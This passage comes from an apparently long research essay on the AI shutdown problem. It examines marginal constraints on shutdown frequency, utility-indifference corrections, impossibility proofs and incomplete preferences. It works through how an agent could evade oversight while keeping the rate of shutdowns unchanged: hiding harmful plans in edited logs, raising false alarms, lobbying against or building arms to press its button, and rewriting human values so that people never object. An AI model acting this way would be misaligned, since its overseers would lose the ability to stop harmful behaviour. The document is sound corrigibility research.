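Limited influence has a similar effect. If the agent's attempt to settle the outcome succeeds with probability *a*, and the outcome otherwise follows the random baseline, the gain is 4.5*a*.

Costs have a less even effect. Moving from random shutdowns to the best placement takes 18 switches in every hundred situations at *s* = 0.1: of ten random shutdowns, on average only one already falls in the worst tenth, so the agent has to prevent nine and cause nine others. Let each switch cost *k*. Since every prevented shutdown needs a caused one to balance it, a pair of switches pays only if the two situations differ in value by more than 2*k*. With *U* between 0 and 100, the best policy is to prevent shutdowns where *U* is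 above 10 + 1.8*k*, cause them where it is below 10 − 0.2*k*, and leave the rest alone. The net gain is

4.5 × (1 − *k*/50)²

At *k* = 10, it falls to 2.88, with about 14 switches per hundred situations instead of 18. At *k* = 25, the agent prevents shutdowns only where *U* is above 55, and at *k* = 50 it prevents none.

The marginal constraint helps here by raising the threshold for interference. Without it, the agent would prevent any shutdown from which it would lose more than *k*, so at *k* = 10 it would interfere wherever *U* was above 10. With it, the agent interferes only where *U* is above 28. But those are the situations where it would lose the most from shutdown. If they are also the dangerous ones, *k* is the weakest deterrent to reassignment where reassignment would do the most harm.

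Real influence is seldom all or nothing, and economists have a convenient model of the cases in between. Fahli and Galichon describe a version of the transport problem that subtracts a penalty, with strength *ε*, for plans that concentrate too much on a few combinations. When the marginals are fixed, this amounts to charging the agent for moving away from independence. Its best policy is then a smooth curve:

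P(shutdown | *U*) = 1 / (1 + exp((*U* − *t*)/*ε*))

Here *t* is the number that makes the average probability equal *s*. In the running example with *ε* = 10, the agent shuts down 63% of the time when *U* is close to 0 and about 1% of the time when *U* is 50. It gains about 3.7 before subtracting the penalty, compared with 4.5 without friction. The agent's behaviour depends only on the ratio of utility to *ε*, so multiplying all utilities by ten has the same effect as dividing *ε* by ten. Friction that is strong enough to keep an agent honest on small jobs may therefore be too weak on large ones.

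### When the agent has nothing to gain

In one case the agent has no incentive at all. Suppose its utility is the sum of a part that depends only on the situation and a part that depends only on whether it shuts down:

*u*(situation, outcome) = *a*(situation) + *b*(outcome)

The agent's expected utility is then the average of *a* plus the average of *b*. Each average depends on a single marginal, so every coupling gives the agent the same expected utility. Equivalently, the loss from shutdown is the same in every situation, as in the last row of the table above. If the value of shutdown itself varies between situations, the earlier formulas still hold with *U* replaced by the difference in value between continuing and shutting down, and this difference must be constant for all couplings to have the same expected utility.

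Decision theorists call this condition additive independence. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, defined independence as indifference between certain pairs of gambles and showed that the utility of a combination is then a sum of one term for each variable. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, define variables as additively independent if the agent is indifferent between any two distributions with the same marginals. This definition fits a marginal constraint exactly, and variables meet it if and only if utility is such a sum.

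The condition is stricter than it may look. Bacchus and Grove consider someone for whom being healthy and wealthy has utility 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1, and neither 0. This person prefers better health whether rich or poor, and more wealth whether healthy or ill, so in that sense neither preference depends on the other. But if health and wealth each have probability one half, expected utility is 2 when they are independent and 2.5 when they always occur together. Similarly, an agent can dislike shutdown in every situation, and rank the situations the same way whether or not it shuts down, and still gain by changing which situations it shuts down in.

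Work on attitudes to correlation describes what happens when the condition fails. In *Increasing Generalized Correlation*, Epstein and Tanny (1980) define an elementary change that moves a little probability from the two mixed combinations (high with low, and low with high) to the two matched ones, leaving the marginals unchanged. They call a utility function correlation-averse if this change lowers expected utility and correlation-affine if it raises it, and they show that a utility function is neutral only if it is a sum of separate functions of each variable. When the utility function is differentiable, the sign of its mixed second derivative determines which case applies, a result they credit to Richard (1975).

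Attitudes to risk can create attitudes to correlation. If an agent's utility is a concave function of a total, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before, the agent is averse to correlation between the parts of the total. Consider an agent that runs two data centres, each of which shuts down with probability 0.1, and whose utility is the square root of the number still running. Its expected utility is about 1.27 if the two always shut down together and about 1.33 if they never do. It would therefore prefer that they never shut down together, while overseers facing a fault in both centres would want to stop both. A rule on how often each centre shuts down doesn't prevent this conflict. Similar preferences arise over time. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) studies people who dislike consumption that tends to persist from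 one period to the next. To remove the incentive, the agent's utility has to be additive across everything it could rearrange, including its other shutdowns.

Few useful goals have this form. An agent rewarded a fixed amount for each hour of operation might have such a goal, but an agent that cares about results will usually lose more from an interruption on some days than on others. A designer could try to impose additivity, for example by compensating the agent so that shutting down and continuing are equally good for it in each situation. Even approximate additivity would help, because the agent gains less from changing the dependence when its losses from interruption vary less.

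Even exact additivity only makes the agent indifferent between couplings, so it has no preference for keeping the one the overseers have. The agent might change which situations end in shutdown merely to save a little effort, just as the simulated child asked the nearer parent.

### The best case for marginal constraints

Economists have studied rules that fix only frequencies, and some of their results are favourable. In *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022), an informed sender promises to follow a policy for sending messages and may later tamper with them, as long as each message is still sent as often as promised. This reflects the fact that outsiders can often see totals but not individual decisions. For example, many universities publish how many students get each grade, but outsiders can't check which students deserved which grades. A policy is credible if the sender can't gain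 by tampering in this way.

In one of their examples, 30% of a used-car seller's cars are good and 70% are bad. The seller marks each car as a pass or a fail, and a buyer will pay a fixed price for a car that is at least as likely to be good as bad. The seller gets 2 for any car it sells, and an unsold car is worth 1 to it if good and 0 if bad. If buyers could trust the seller, its best policy would be to pass all the good cars and three sevenths of the bad ones, so that 60% of the cars pass and half of those are good. But if buyers go on trusting the pass mark, the seller can do better by failing all the good cars and passing the same number of bad ones in their place. It still passes 60% of the cars, and its average payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.5 per car. Buyers who expect this will not trust the mark, so the seller sells no cars.

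The second example keeps the same proportions but makes the sender a school and the receiver an employer. The school earns 2 for placing a strong student, 1 for placing a weak one and nothing for a student without a job. If it failed the strong students and passed weak ones in their place, its average payoff would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The policy is therefore credible, and here the employer only needs to observe the overall share of passes.

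Lin and Liu prove that the difference comes down to cyclical monotonicity. A policy is safe from tampering if and only if, for every list of states θ₁, …, θₙ and the actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that go with them under the policy,

Σ *u*(θᵢ, *a*ᵢ) ≥ Σ *u*(θᵢ, *a*ᵢ₊₁)

where *u* is the sender's utility and the last state on the right takes the first action. In the server example, the logs are the messages and pressing the button is the action. The condition then requires that shutdown never costs the agent more in a situation where the overseers stop it than in one where they let it continue. A marginal constraint protects the overseers' judgement if the agent, asked to choose the same number of shutdowns, would have been content with their choice.

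They also show that every policy is credible if the sender's utility is a sum of the kind described above. If the sender's utility is strictly supermodular and the receiver's is submodular, so that they want states and actions paired in opposite ways, the receiver acts as if there were no messages. Overseers in that position would lose nothing by ignoring the logs. When both utilities are supermodular and the receiver has only two actions, at least one of the sender's best policies is credible. This looks encouraging for shutdown, which is a choice between two actions.

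Even if the sender's policy is credible, it may not be worth much to the receiver. In the school example, the employer gains 1 from each strong student it hires and loses 1 from each weak one. It hires equal numbers of both, so it is no better off than if it had hired nobody.

A more ambitious argument uses quotas, which can make people report honestly when they would otherwise exaggerate. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, consider two people choosing between options *a* and *b*. Each person's preference for *b* over *a* is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The aim is to pick the option with the larger total benefit, but each person would always claim to feel strongly. If they face many such decisions at once, a rule can require each person to report each of the four values on exactly a quarter of them. Claiming to feel strongly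 about one decision then uses up a claim they may need for another, so the best strategy is to make the strong claims where they are true.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that such a quota brings the outcome as close as desired to the intended one as the number of decisions *K* grows. Some false reports are unavoidable because a person's true preferences will rarely match the quota exactly. The share of false reports shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found that one bound in the paper was too tight, but the theorem holds with a looser bound.

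The theorem has demanding assumptions. Each person's preferences must be independent of everyone else's and must not depend on what the others know. Whoever sets the quota must know how often each preference occurs and have no separate interest in the outcome. The intended outcome must be efficient for the people who report, meaning that no other rule would make one of them better off on average without making another worse off. If we apply this efficiency condition directly to a single agent that always prefers to continue, the only efficient rule is that it never shuts down.

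*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) replaces efficiency with a weaker condition that does fit a single agent. As the number of decisions grows, quotas can achieve a rule if and only if it is cyclically monotone for those who report. In the paper's simplest example, a manager has a resource, such as computing power, for some of an employee's projects. The employee always wants the resource, but it is worth more on some projects than on others. If the employee can divide a fixed total probability of receiving the resource among the projects, the employee will put that probability where the resource is worth most, as the manager wanted. An agent with a fixed probability of continuing faces the same problem and will continue where continuing is worth most to it.

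Another example, closer to oversight, involves a doctor who is inclined to prescribe too many opioids. A quota makes the doctor choose which patients get the drug. With 100 patients and the right quota, the expected number who get the wrong treatment is at most five. If the doctor has many patients and the quota underestimates the need by one percentage point, fewer than 2% get the wrong treatment. This is a strong result for a rule that uses no information about individual patients. It works because the doctor, though too generous, still cares more about treating patients in pain than about treating the others.

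Ball and Kattwinkel note that rules that are efficient for the agents may be unattractive to the principal, the party that sets the quota. For shutdown, whether this happens depends on how the agent's stake in continuing is related to harm. In the earlier example of a hundred nights, with ten harmful plans and ten presses, we assume that the agent can reassign the presses freely and that its plans all differ in value.

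| How the harmful plans rank in value to the agent | Harmful plans stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| They are its ten least valuable plans | 10 |
| Their value is unrelated to harm | 1, on average |
| They are its ten most valuable plans | 0 |

The overseers stop eight harmful plans at baseline. In the first case, the agent's freedom helps them. This could happen because a software fault that wipes records may also ruin the agent's task. In the last case, the harm comes from a shortcut that the agent finds profitable. The middle case is perhaps the most troubling, because seven more harmful plans go ahead even though the agent has nothing against the overseers' aims. It moves the presses to nights that matter little to it, and those nights are no more likely than others to be dangerous. So the agent's interests must favor shutdown in the same situations as the overseers' interests do, rather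 than merely not oppose them.

A quota needs no such agreement if the overseers decide how to use it. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) studies a receiver who commits in advance to taking each action with a fixed overall frequency, then uses what the sender reveals to choose the best cases for each action. The paper shows that such a rule is optimal even when the receiver is unsure what the sender wants and what information the sender can provide. Overseers could similarly decide to press the button on ten nights in a hundred and pick the ten that look worst. The probability of shutdown would be the same as under a rule imposed on the agent, but the overseers would choose the coupling, at least as far as they could trust the logs.

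## Does making the agent indifferent to shutdown remove the incentive?

An agent gains by moving its shutdowns from situations where it loses more utility to situations where it loses less. Designers could add utility to make up for what it loses from shutdown, instead of forbidding it to interfere. Researchers call this approach utility indifference.

### Paying the agent for shutdown

A fixed reward for being shut down is hard to set correctly. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent will give something up to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if the reward is too low, and to cause it to be pressed if the reward is too high. In the second case, the agent might even do harm deliberately so that people press the button.

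Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows both effects in a simulated car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until the public decides to end petrol car production and presses a button. After that, each petrol car gives a reward of −2, so the agent builds electric cars. The agent can also lobby to hasten or delay the press, but it makes a tenth fewer cars while lobbying. It lobbies for delay if an electric car is worth 1.5 after the press, and for an earlier press if it is worth 2.5. Among the values Holtman tried, the agent didn't lobby only when an electric car was worth 2.

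The right payment also changes over time. An agent that wins a lottery has more to lose from shutdown than it did the day before, so it has to recalculate the payment as its circumstances change.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI that turns against people. An AI that doesn't care whether the explosives go off has no reason to seize them first. The detonation depends on a chance event *X*. Armstrong groups the possible worlds so that all the worlds in a group have the same history up to *X*, and then adjusts the utility of the worlds where *X* happens:

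*v*(*ω*) = *u*(*ω*) − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀)

Here *u* is the original utility of a world *ω*, *E*₁ is the part of its group where *X* happens, *E*₀ is the part where it doesn't, and *U* is the average utility of each part. After the adjustment, both parts have the same average utility.

Soares and colleagues adapt this to a button that people press. The agent takes an action *a*, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. Its normal goal is *U*<sub>N</sub>, and a second utility function, *U*<sub>S</sub>, rewards shutting down. It receives *U*<sub>N</sub> if there is no press and *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*) if there is one, where the correction term is

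*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*]

The first part pays the agent what it would have expected without a press. The second takes away whatever it expects to get from shutting down. Once the press has happened, nothing the agent does can change *f*(*a*), so it maximises *U*<sub>S</sub> and shuts down. Before that, its expected utility if a press comes is

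E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*] + *f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*]

It expects the same if no press comes, so the probability of a press drops out:

E[*U*; *a*] = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*]

The agent will therefore give up nothing just to make a press more or less likely. But the right-hand side is an average over the situations without a press, and the agent may be able to choose which situations those are.

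### Managing the news

Suppose again that the agent's plan is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and that the agent can arrange in advance which values will lead to a press. If presses fall at random, the plan's average value when there is no press is 50. If they fall on the lowest tenth of values, that average rises to 55. The table compares this agent with one that has no correction and gets nothing when it shuts down.

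| Probability of shutdown | No correction: random shutdowns | No correction: best placement | With correction: random shutdowns | With correction: best placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 | 49.5 | 50 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9.5 | 50 | 95 |

The correction changes the agent's best outcome from one where shutdowns are rare to one where they are nearly certain, as long as it keeps running in the very best cases. The agent may therefore even seek shutdown. For any shutdown probability *s*, the correction also multiplies the gain from reassignment by 1/(1 − *s*), because the agent averages that gain over only the situations in which it continues.

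In the server example, a night with a harmful plan was worth 10 to the agent and a harmless night 2. At baseline, the 90 nights without a press are worth 2.18 each on average. If the agent hides eight harmful plans and raises eight false alarms, the average rises to 2.89. If it gets itself shut down on all 90 harmless nights and runs only on the ten harmful ones, the average rises to 10. A marginal constraint would rule out this last strategy, since it takes 90 presses instead of 10, but would still allow the agent to hide eight harmful plans and raise eight false alarms.

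The correction also makes penalties a weaker deterrent. Without it, the reassignment stopped benefiting the agent once the penalty for each switch reached 4. The corrected agent ignores any penalty that falls only on nights with a press, including the penalty for a false alarm. It counts only the penalties on the eight nights when it hides something, so the penalty for each switch has to reach 8 before the reassignment stops benefiting it.

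Soares and colleagues found this flaw in their own proposal. In their example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the button on tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must then have landed heads, so building the arm is worth 10. The agent acts as if building the arm prevented tails. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used to criticise evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever action would be the best news about the world.

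They add that the agent also has an incentive to prevent presses that would follow good luck. If an arm already presses the button when a coin lands heads, the agent will want to remove it, and if people tend to press when the agent does very well by its own untrusted goal, it will want to change the people. Replacing the arm with one that presses on tails would raise the agent's expected utility from 0 to 10 and leave the probability of a press at one half. An agent that can't reach its button might commit to acting destructively after every disappointment, so that someone else presses the button.

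### Imagining the button unpressed

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but leave the details to future work. The agent would judge each action by what would happen if an outside intervention kept the button from being pressed and left everything else alone, rather than by what is likely given that nobody pressed it. In the usual notation, it would maximise E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | do(no press); *a*]. The intervention doesn't change how the coin lands, so watching the coin and building the arm are both worth 5. In the example with values from 0 to 100, the agent expects 50 regardless of which values the shutdowns coincide with.

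This removes the incentive to reassign, but it also makes the agent ignore information. Overseers who walk towards the button have probably noticed something wrong, and an agent that always imagines the button unpressed will treat their approach as irrelevant to its plans. A comment on the post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which develops a causal method of this kind, says that an agent should respond to signs of a coming shutdown and limit the damage, without trying to influence whether the button is pressed. Another post, *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, leaves open whether some version of indifference can avoid such counterfactuals.

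A comment on *Stop button towards a causal solution*, a later proposal, points to a related fault. The commenter imagines an agent that expects little from its normal goal and considers frightening people into wanting to shut it down. The agent drops the plan because its utility function responds only to a wish for shutdown created by a hypothetical intervention, not to one caused by its own behaviour. That is the right result here, but the same reasoning might lead an agent to disregard people who want it stopped because of something it actually did.

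### Two reasonable conditions that conflict

Some fault of this general kind is unavoidable. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, posted on the forum LessWrong, concerns an agent that should pursue a utility function *U* while remaining indifferent to some event. It considers two conditions:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
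- **Weak indifference.** If one action has higher expected utility than another both given that the event happens and given that it doesn't, the agent prefers it.

The first condition requires the agent to be competent whenever its choice does not affect the probability of the event. The second requires it never to sacrifice anything to change that probability. Both follow from plausible readings of the requirements in the 2015 paper, which Nayebi (2026) still starts from.

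To show that they conflict, the post describes a war between Northland and Southland that exactly one of them will win. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier charges a small fee for carrying a bet against the country he visits. He also campaigns for peace and will probably persuade that country's king to surrender. In the table, the first letter of each action shows where the courier goes and the second shows which side the agent backs.

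| Action | Chance that Northland wins | Overall expected utility | Expected utility if Northland wins | Expected utility if Southland wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| NS | 10% | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| SN | 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| SS | 90% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The two conditions then imply four preferences.

| The agent must prefer | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NS to NN | Sane pure bets | Same probability, and 0.8 is more than 0.1 |
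| SS to NS | Weak indifference | Better by 0.1 whichever side wins |
| SN to SS | Sane pure bets | Same probability, and 0.8 is more than 0.1 |
| NN to SN | Weak indifference | Better by 0.1 whichever side wins |

This is a circle, so no agent with consistent preferences can satisfy both conditions in every case. The post shows that one can build such a case for any utility function that distinguishes between at least two outcomes. Thornley also proves three theorems with similar conclusions. They show that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, even when doing so requires a sacrifice.

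The circle arises because the conditions use different parts of the joint distribution. Sane pure bets ranks actions with the same marginal probability, placing higher the one whose payoffs coincide with the more likely outcome. Weak indifference depends only on the averages conditional on each outcome, not on how likely the outcomes are. SS is better than NS whichever side wins but much worse overall, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox.

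Neither sane pure bets nor weak indifference protects the overseers' judgement. In the server example, reassignment leaves the probability of a press at 0.1 and gains the agent 64 over a hundred nights, so sane pure bets requires it if switches lose the agent no value. Weak indifference permits it, because the average value of a night without a press rises, while a night with a press has zero value both before and after. If the agent also got slightly more value from nights with a press, weak indifference would require the reassignment too.

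One comment on the post suggests a way out that shows the same gap. The agent could toss a fair coin to choose between NS and SN. It would still expect 0.8, and it could "claim supreme unbiasedness", since each country would win half the time and would look evenly matched to anyone who counted only victories. But the agent would always bet against the country the courier was about to ruin, so it would win its bet nine times in ten.

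### Which condition to give up

The agent of Soares and colleagues doesn't make sane pure bets. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible a year from now and is offered a bet on its own shutdown. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody presses the shutdown button and destroys a million if somebody does. It stays sealed for 364 days and has no effect on the button. The agent accepts however likely a press is, because it counts only the cases without one. An agent that imagines the button unpressed also accepts, because the bet always wins under that supposition.

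A commenter argues that the first condition, sane pure bets, is itself undesirable, even though accepting such a bet looks foolish, which seems to be a reason to keep that condition and relax the second. In the commenter's example, an AI uses medicine to make people more intelligent and gets more credit for earlier results. It could run careful studies together with people, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence at once and also rewrites people's values, so that they love the AI and never want to shut it down. The probability of a press is close to zero either way, and the virus gives faster results, so an agent that satisfies sane pure bets prefers the virus. The condition ignores why the probability is low, which is that people are content in one case and that the AI has removed their ability to object in the other. This is the main complaint against marginal constraints in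 another form, except that here presses disappear altogether.

The commenter proposes a weighted sum of two causal terms:

*λ*<sub>N</sub> E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | do(*a*), do(no press)] + *λ*<sub>S</sub> E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | do(*a*), do(press)]

Designers would choose the weights according to how much they expect to need shutdown. Unlike the 2015 correction, the second term gives the agent a reason to keep itself able to shut down. The commenter concedes that no single utility function seems to produce this behaviour, and doesn't know whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep behaving this way.

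Another commenter proposed an agent that cares only about what happens while its on-switch is on. Someone replied that such an agent would bet at arbitrarily poor odds that the switch would stay on. A third commenter rejected indifference as a goal and said an agent should want to shut down when its users want it to. Someone answered that such an agent also has a reason to make sure its users never want it to shut down, either by helping them or by seeming to help them. The post itself recommends looking for agents that violate one or both conditions in limited and predictable ways.

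### Compensation for each situation

The 2015 correction compensates the agent as if every situation were average. In the example with values from 0 to 100, suppose that shutdowns fall on the worst tenth, so that a press is worth 55 to the agent. It would then gain 50 from a press when its plan is worth 5 and lose 40 when its plan is worth 95. Armstrong's original formula avoids this problem because it compares only worlds with the same history. Armstrong proves that histories can be grouped together without losing the indifference, but his proof requires *X* to be equally probable whatever came before, which is one reason he recommends something like a quantum measurement. A person's decision to press a button does depend on what came before, which is why it is useful.

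If the agent instead receives, in each situation, what its plan was worth there, it expects 50 no matter which situations the presses occur in. Shutdown then leaves its expected utility unchanged in every situation, so every coupling gives it the same expected utility.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates such corrective rewards with a robot at a concert. The robot first decides who gets an over-18 wristband at the door. It later works at the bar, where it earns 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Staff check one attendee in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if they find that it decided wrongly. It gives everyone a wristband, which is worth 0.99 per attendee, compared with about 0.5 for giving them only to people who look old enough. To remove this incentive, the robot is given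 a corrective reward when it changes jobs, equal to what it could still have earned under its first goal from that point on, minus what it will earn at the bar. This cancels the benefit of the extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to judging by appearance.

Another of their methods ties the reward to what would have happened under a default policy. The robot gets credit for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's identity, whether or not they have one now. In the server case, the agent's reward would depend on whether the overseers would have pressed the button if it had left the logs alone. Editing the logs can't change that, so the reward preserves the baseline dependence. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the method doesn't help give people control in the actual world. If the overseers press tonight for a reason that the agent's model didn't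 foresee, the reward doesn't change.

For that purpose, they use events that the agent can't influence or tell apart from the real one, such as the rare checks by staff. The robot's reward then depends only on the attendees whom staff check, and the robot never knows in advance who they will be. One formal condition is that these events are statistically independent of the rewards attached to them, so the designer has to settle that part of the dependence beforehand.

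Another method, "effective disbelief", makes an agent act as if some event could never happen, by giving it a constant reward whenever the event happens. The event has to be unriggable, meaning that the agent can't change its probability. This condition constrains only the event's marginal probability, so the agent can still change what the event depends on. Suppose the agent can rewire a button-pressing arm before a coin toss but not after, and the arm presses on either heads or tails. A press has probability one half with either wiring, so it is unriggable, but the agent still gains by choosing tails.

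The timing of the compensating reward also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which studies agents that learn their goals from people, considers a reward equal to what the agent expects once it has reached a state where people can press the button. The agent may still gain by avoiding such states or by turning itself into an agent without a button. If avoiding them would leave the agent slightly worse off, it lets people shut it down, but the paper calls this arrangement brittle.

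### What remains of the lobbying

Holtman also calculates the correction from the actual state of the world when someone presses the button. It equals the expected value of continuing with the agent's normal goal from that state, minus the expected value of following the new one. In the car factory, the agent without this correction lobbied at every level of lobbying power above zero that Holtman tried, while the agent with it never lobbied.

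The 2015 correction did badly there. The simulated agent could foresee the button press with certainty, so calculating the average without a press meant dividing zero by zero, a problem Armstrong had warned of in 2010. When Holtman set the undefined value to zero, the agent lobbied much as it had without any correction.

Holtman also simulated the arm from the coin example. The agent could build an arm and gamble, doubling its output for that step if it won. If it lost, it would build no cars and the arm would press the button.

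| Agent | When it gambled |
|---|---|
| No correction | At a 70% chance of winning, but not at 60% |
| 2015 correction | At every chance tried, down to 30% |
| Holtman's correction | Above 50%, with indifference at exactly 50% |

Holtman's agent judges a gamble only by its odds and is indifferent to whether the button press coincides with bad luck. It therefore takes a favorable gamble even when that includes building an arm that presses the button if the agent loses. Holtman counts this as violating the requirement that the agent not cause presses. The suggested remedy is to make arms expensive and to offer the same gamble without one.

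Very small incentives can sway an otherwise indifferent agent. In another simulation, the agent could press the button itself or disable it. It did neither when either action reduced car production in that step by 1%, but did one or the other when either raised production by 1%. Holtman thinks designers can usually make interference hard enough to deter the agent, for example with a button that counts as pressed whenever an operations centre stops sending signed permission messages. To interfere, the agent would then have to break the encryption or attack the centre.

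The correction itself causes some side effects. One step before the press, the agent will interrupt production to improve the petrol line, although it will never use the improvement. It won't give up even one car to preserve its ability to make electric ones, so Holtman adds a separate penalty for losing that ability. The correction also subtracts what an imagined agent with only the new goal would achieve. An agent that can build a device to recognise and sabotage that imagined agent therefore gets more utility from the correction, and it then lobbies for an earlier press. Holtman removes this incentive with a revised correction.

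In the server example, an agent with payments of this kind would gain nothing from the sixteen switches that were worth 64 to the uncorrected agent, so even a slight disadvantage would deter it. But if clean logs made its ordinary work slightly easier, it would still clean them, and the overseers would miss the harmful nights. Holtman reports a similar case from a later paper, in which an agent that provably meets every requirement on the list may still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

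## Does it help if the agent does not rank shutdown against continuing?

Utility indifference depends on an exact balance between shutdown and continuing. Thornley points out that two theorems behind this difficulty, one by Soares and colleagues and one of his own, assume that the agent has complete preferences. If such an agent finds two options equally good, a slight improvement to one always makes the agent prefer it. An agent with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs of options unranked even after one of them is slightly improved.

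Thornley gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. No utility function can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint.

### Why the desired behaviour leaves a gap

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that any agent that behaves as its overseers want must have such a gap. Take two outcomes in which nobody presses the shutdown button, one worse and one better for the agent's goal, and a third in which somebody does. A useful agent will spend resources to get from the worse unpressed outcome to the better one, but it should not spend anything to move from either of them to the pressed outcome or back. If it refused because it was indifferent, both unpressed outcomes would be as good as the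 pressed one, and so as good as each other, which contradicts the first preference. The alternative to a gap is to give up transitivity, the rule that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and Wentworth thinks that would be much stranger.

But an agent with a gap like this can improve its position by manipulating the button in both directions, which is the trammelling mentioned earlier. Suppose the three outcomes start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

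| | No press, worse outcome | No press, better outcome | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| After causing some presses | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| After also preventing some | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The agent has no preference for either move by itself. Together, the moves change the outcome in ten situations out of a hundred from the worse unpressed outcome to the better one, which the agent prefers, and they return the probability of a press to 0.3. Twenty situations in a hundred now have a different shutdown outcome. If the agent makes the same two moves three times, and always prevents presses that the overseers would have made, it will have replaced all of their presses with its own.

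### A contract about pizza

The argument comes from *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), which was partly a response to Thornley's idea of using incomplete preferences for shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell imagine choosing a pizza together. John (Wentworth) likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David (Lorell) likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Sometimes they are offered a different pizza in exchange for theirs, and either of them can veto the trade. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either, so anchovy corresponds to a press of the shutdown button. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni.

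John and David could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto, so that mushroom can be exchanged for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni. But the two kinds of offer may arrive at different rates. If chances to exchange anchovy for pepperoni are much more common, the pair will end up with less anchovy than before, and David will regret signing. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a random draw at signing that decides whether each veto lapses. For example, if usable chances to exchange anchovy for pepperoni are four times as common as the other kind, John could give up his veto for certain and David could give up his with a probability of one quarter.

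Some combination of probabilities always leaves the frequency of anchovy unchanged, because that frequency rises continuously as John becomes more likely to give up his veto and falls continuously as David becomes more likely to give up his. The contract then only replaces mushroom with pepperoni, which both of them welcome. David accepts the contract because the frequency of anchovy stays the same. Likewise, the agent can accept its bargain with itself because the frequency of presses stays the same, a condition that was supposed to protect the overseers.

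Wentworth and Lorell admit that their argument has some weaknesses. Their traders ignore the future when they accept or refuse an exchange, but consider it when they sign the contract. If the two traders disagree about which offers are coming, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell still conclude that incomplete preferences can't make an agent safe unless someone finds a way around the argument.

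### Two replies

Wentworth's post on the shutdown problem grew out of a discussion with Sami Petersen, whose *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a different rule for choosing, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The pizza traders judge each exchange separately, whereas an agent using Petersen's rule considers whole plans and, roughly, never follows one that it ranked below another it could have followed. Nobody can then lead it through a series of exchanges into paying for something it could have had for free. This matters because people often argue that agents with incomplete preferences will fill the gaps to avoid such exploitation. Thornley makes a similar point about any agent that can make a plan and stick to it.

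Wentworth remained unsure whether Petersen's proposal solves the problem, since the preferences that go into a choice rule may differ from the ones that the agent's behaviour reveals. The table above suggests a more specific worry, that a rule against following inferior plans would lead the agent to manipulate the button if the drawbacks of doing so are small enough. Avoiding exploitation does not help in that case, because the agent is comparing two whole plans, and the one with both manipulations is better by its own standards.

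Thornley replies, in a comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, that trammelling can create a preference where the agent had none but can't reverse one it already has. He imagines an agent that could block the shutdown button, which would make a longer run more likely but leave the agent with less whether shutdown came early or late. The agent therefore already prefers to leave the button alone. For trammelling to reverse this preference, the agent would first have to choose between one particular short run and one particular long run, and only later choose whether to block the button. It would then have to treat some outcomes as impossible and later treat them as possible, which an agent that updates correctly on its evidence never does.

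This reply works if manipulation leaves the agent worse off both with and without a press. In the table, the agent's position with a press doesn't change, but the share of better outcomes among situations without a press rises from three sevenths to four sevenths. If the two moves don't themselves make the agent worse off, an agent with the kind of preference Thornley relies on will therefore prefer to make them.

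### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Under Thornley's 2025 proposal, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), no improvement, however large, can make the agent prefer one trajectory, or possible life, to another of a different length. Thornley means this as a last line of defence in case agents learn the wrong goals, so his main example is an agent that wants only paperclips.

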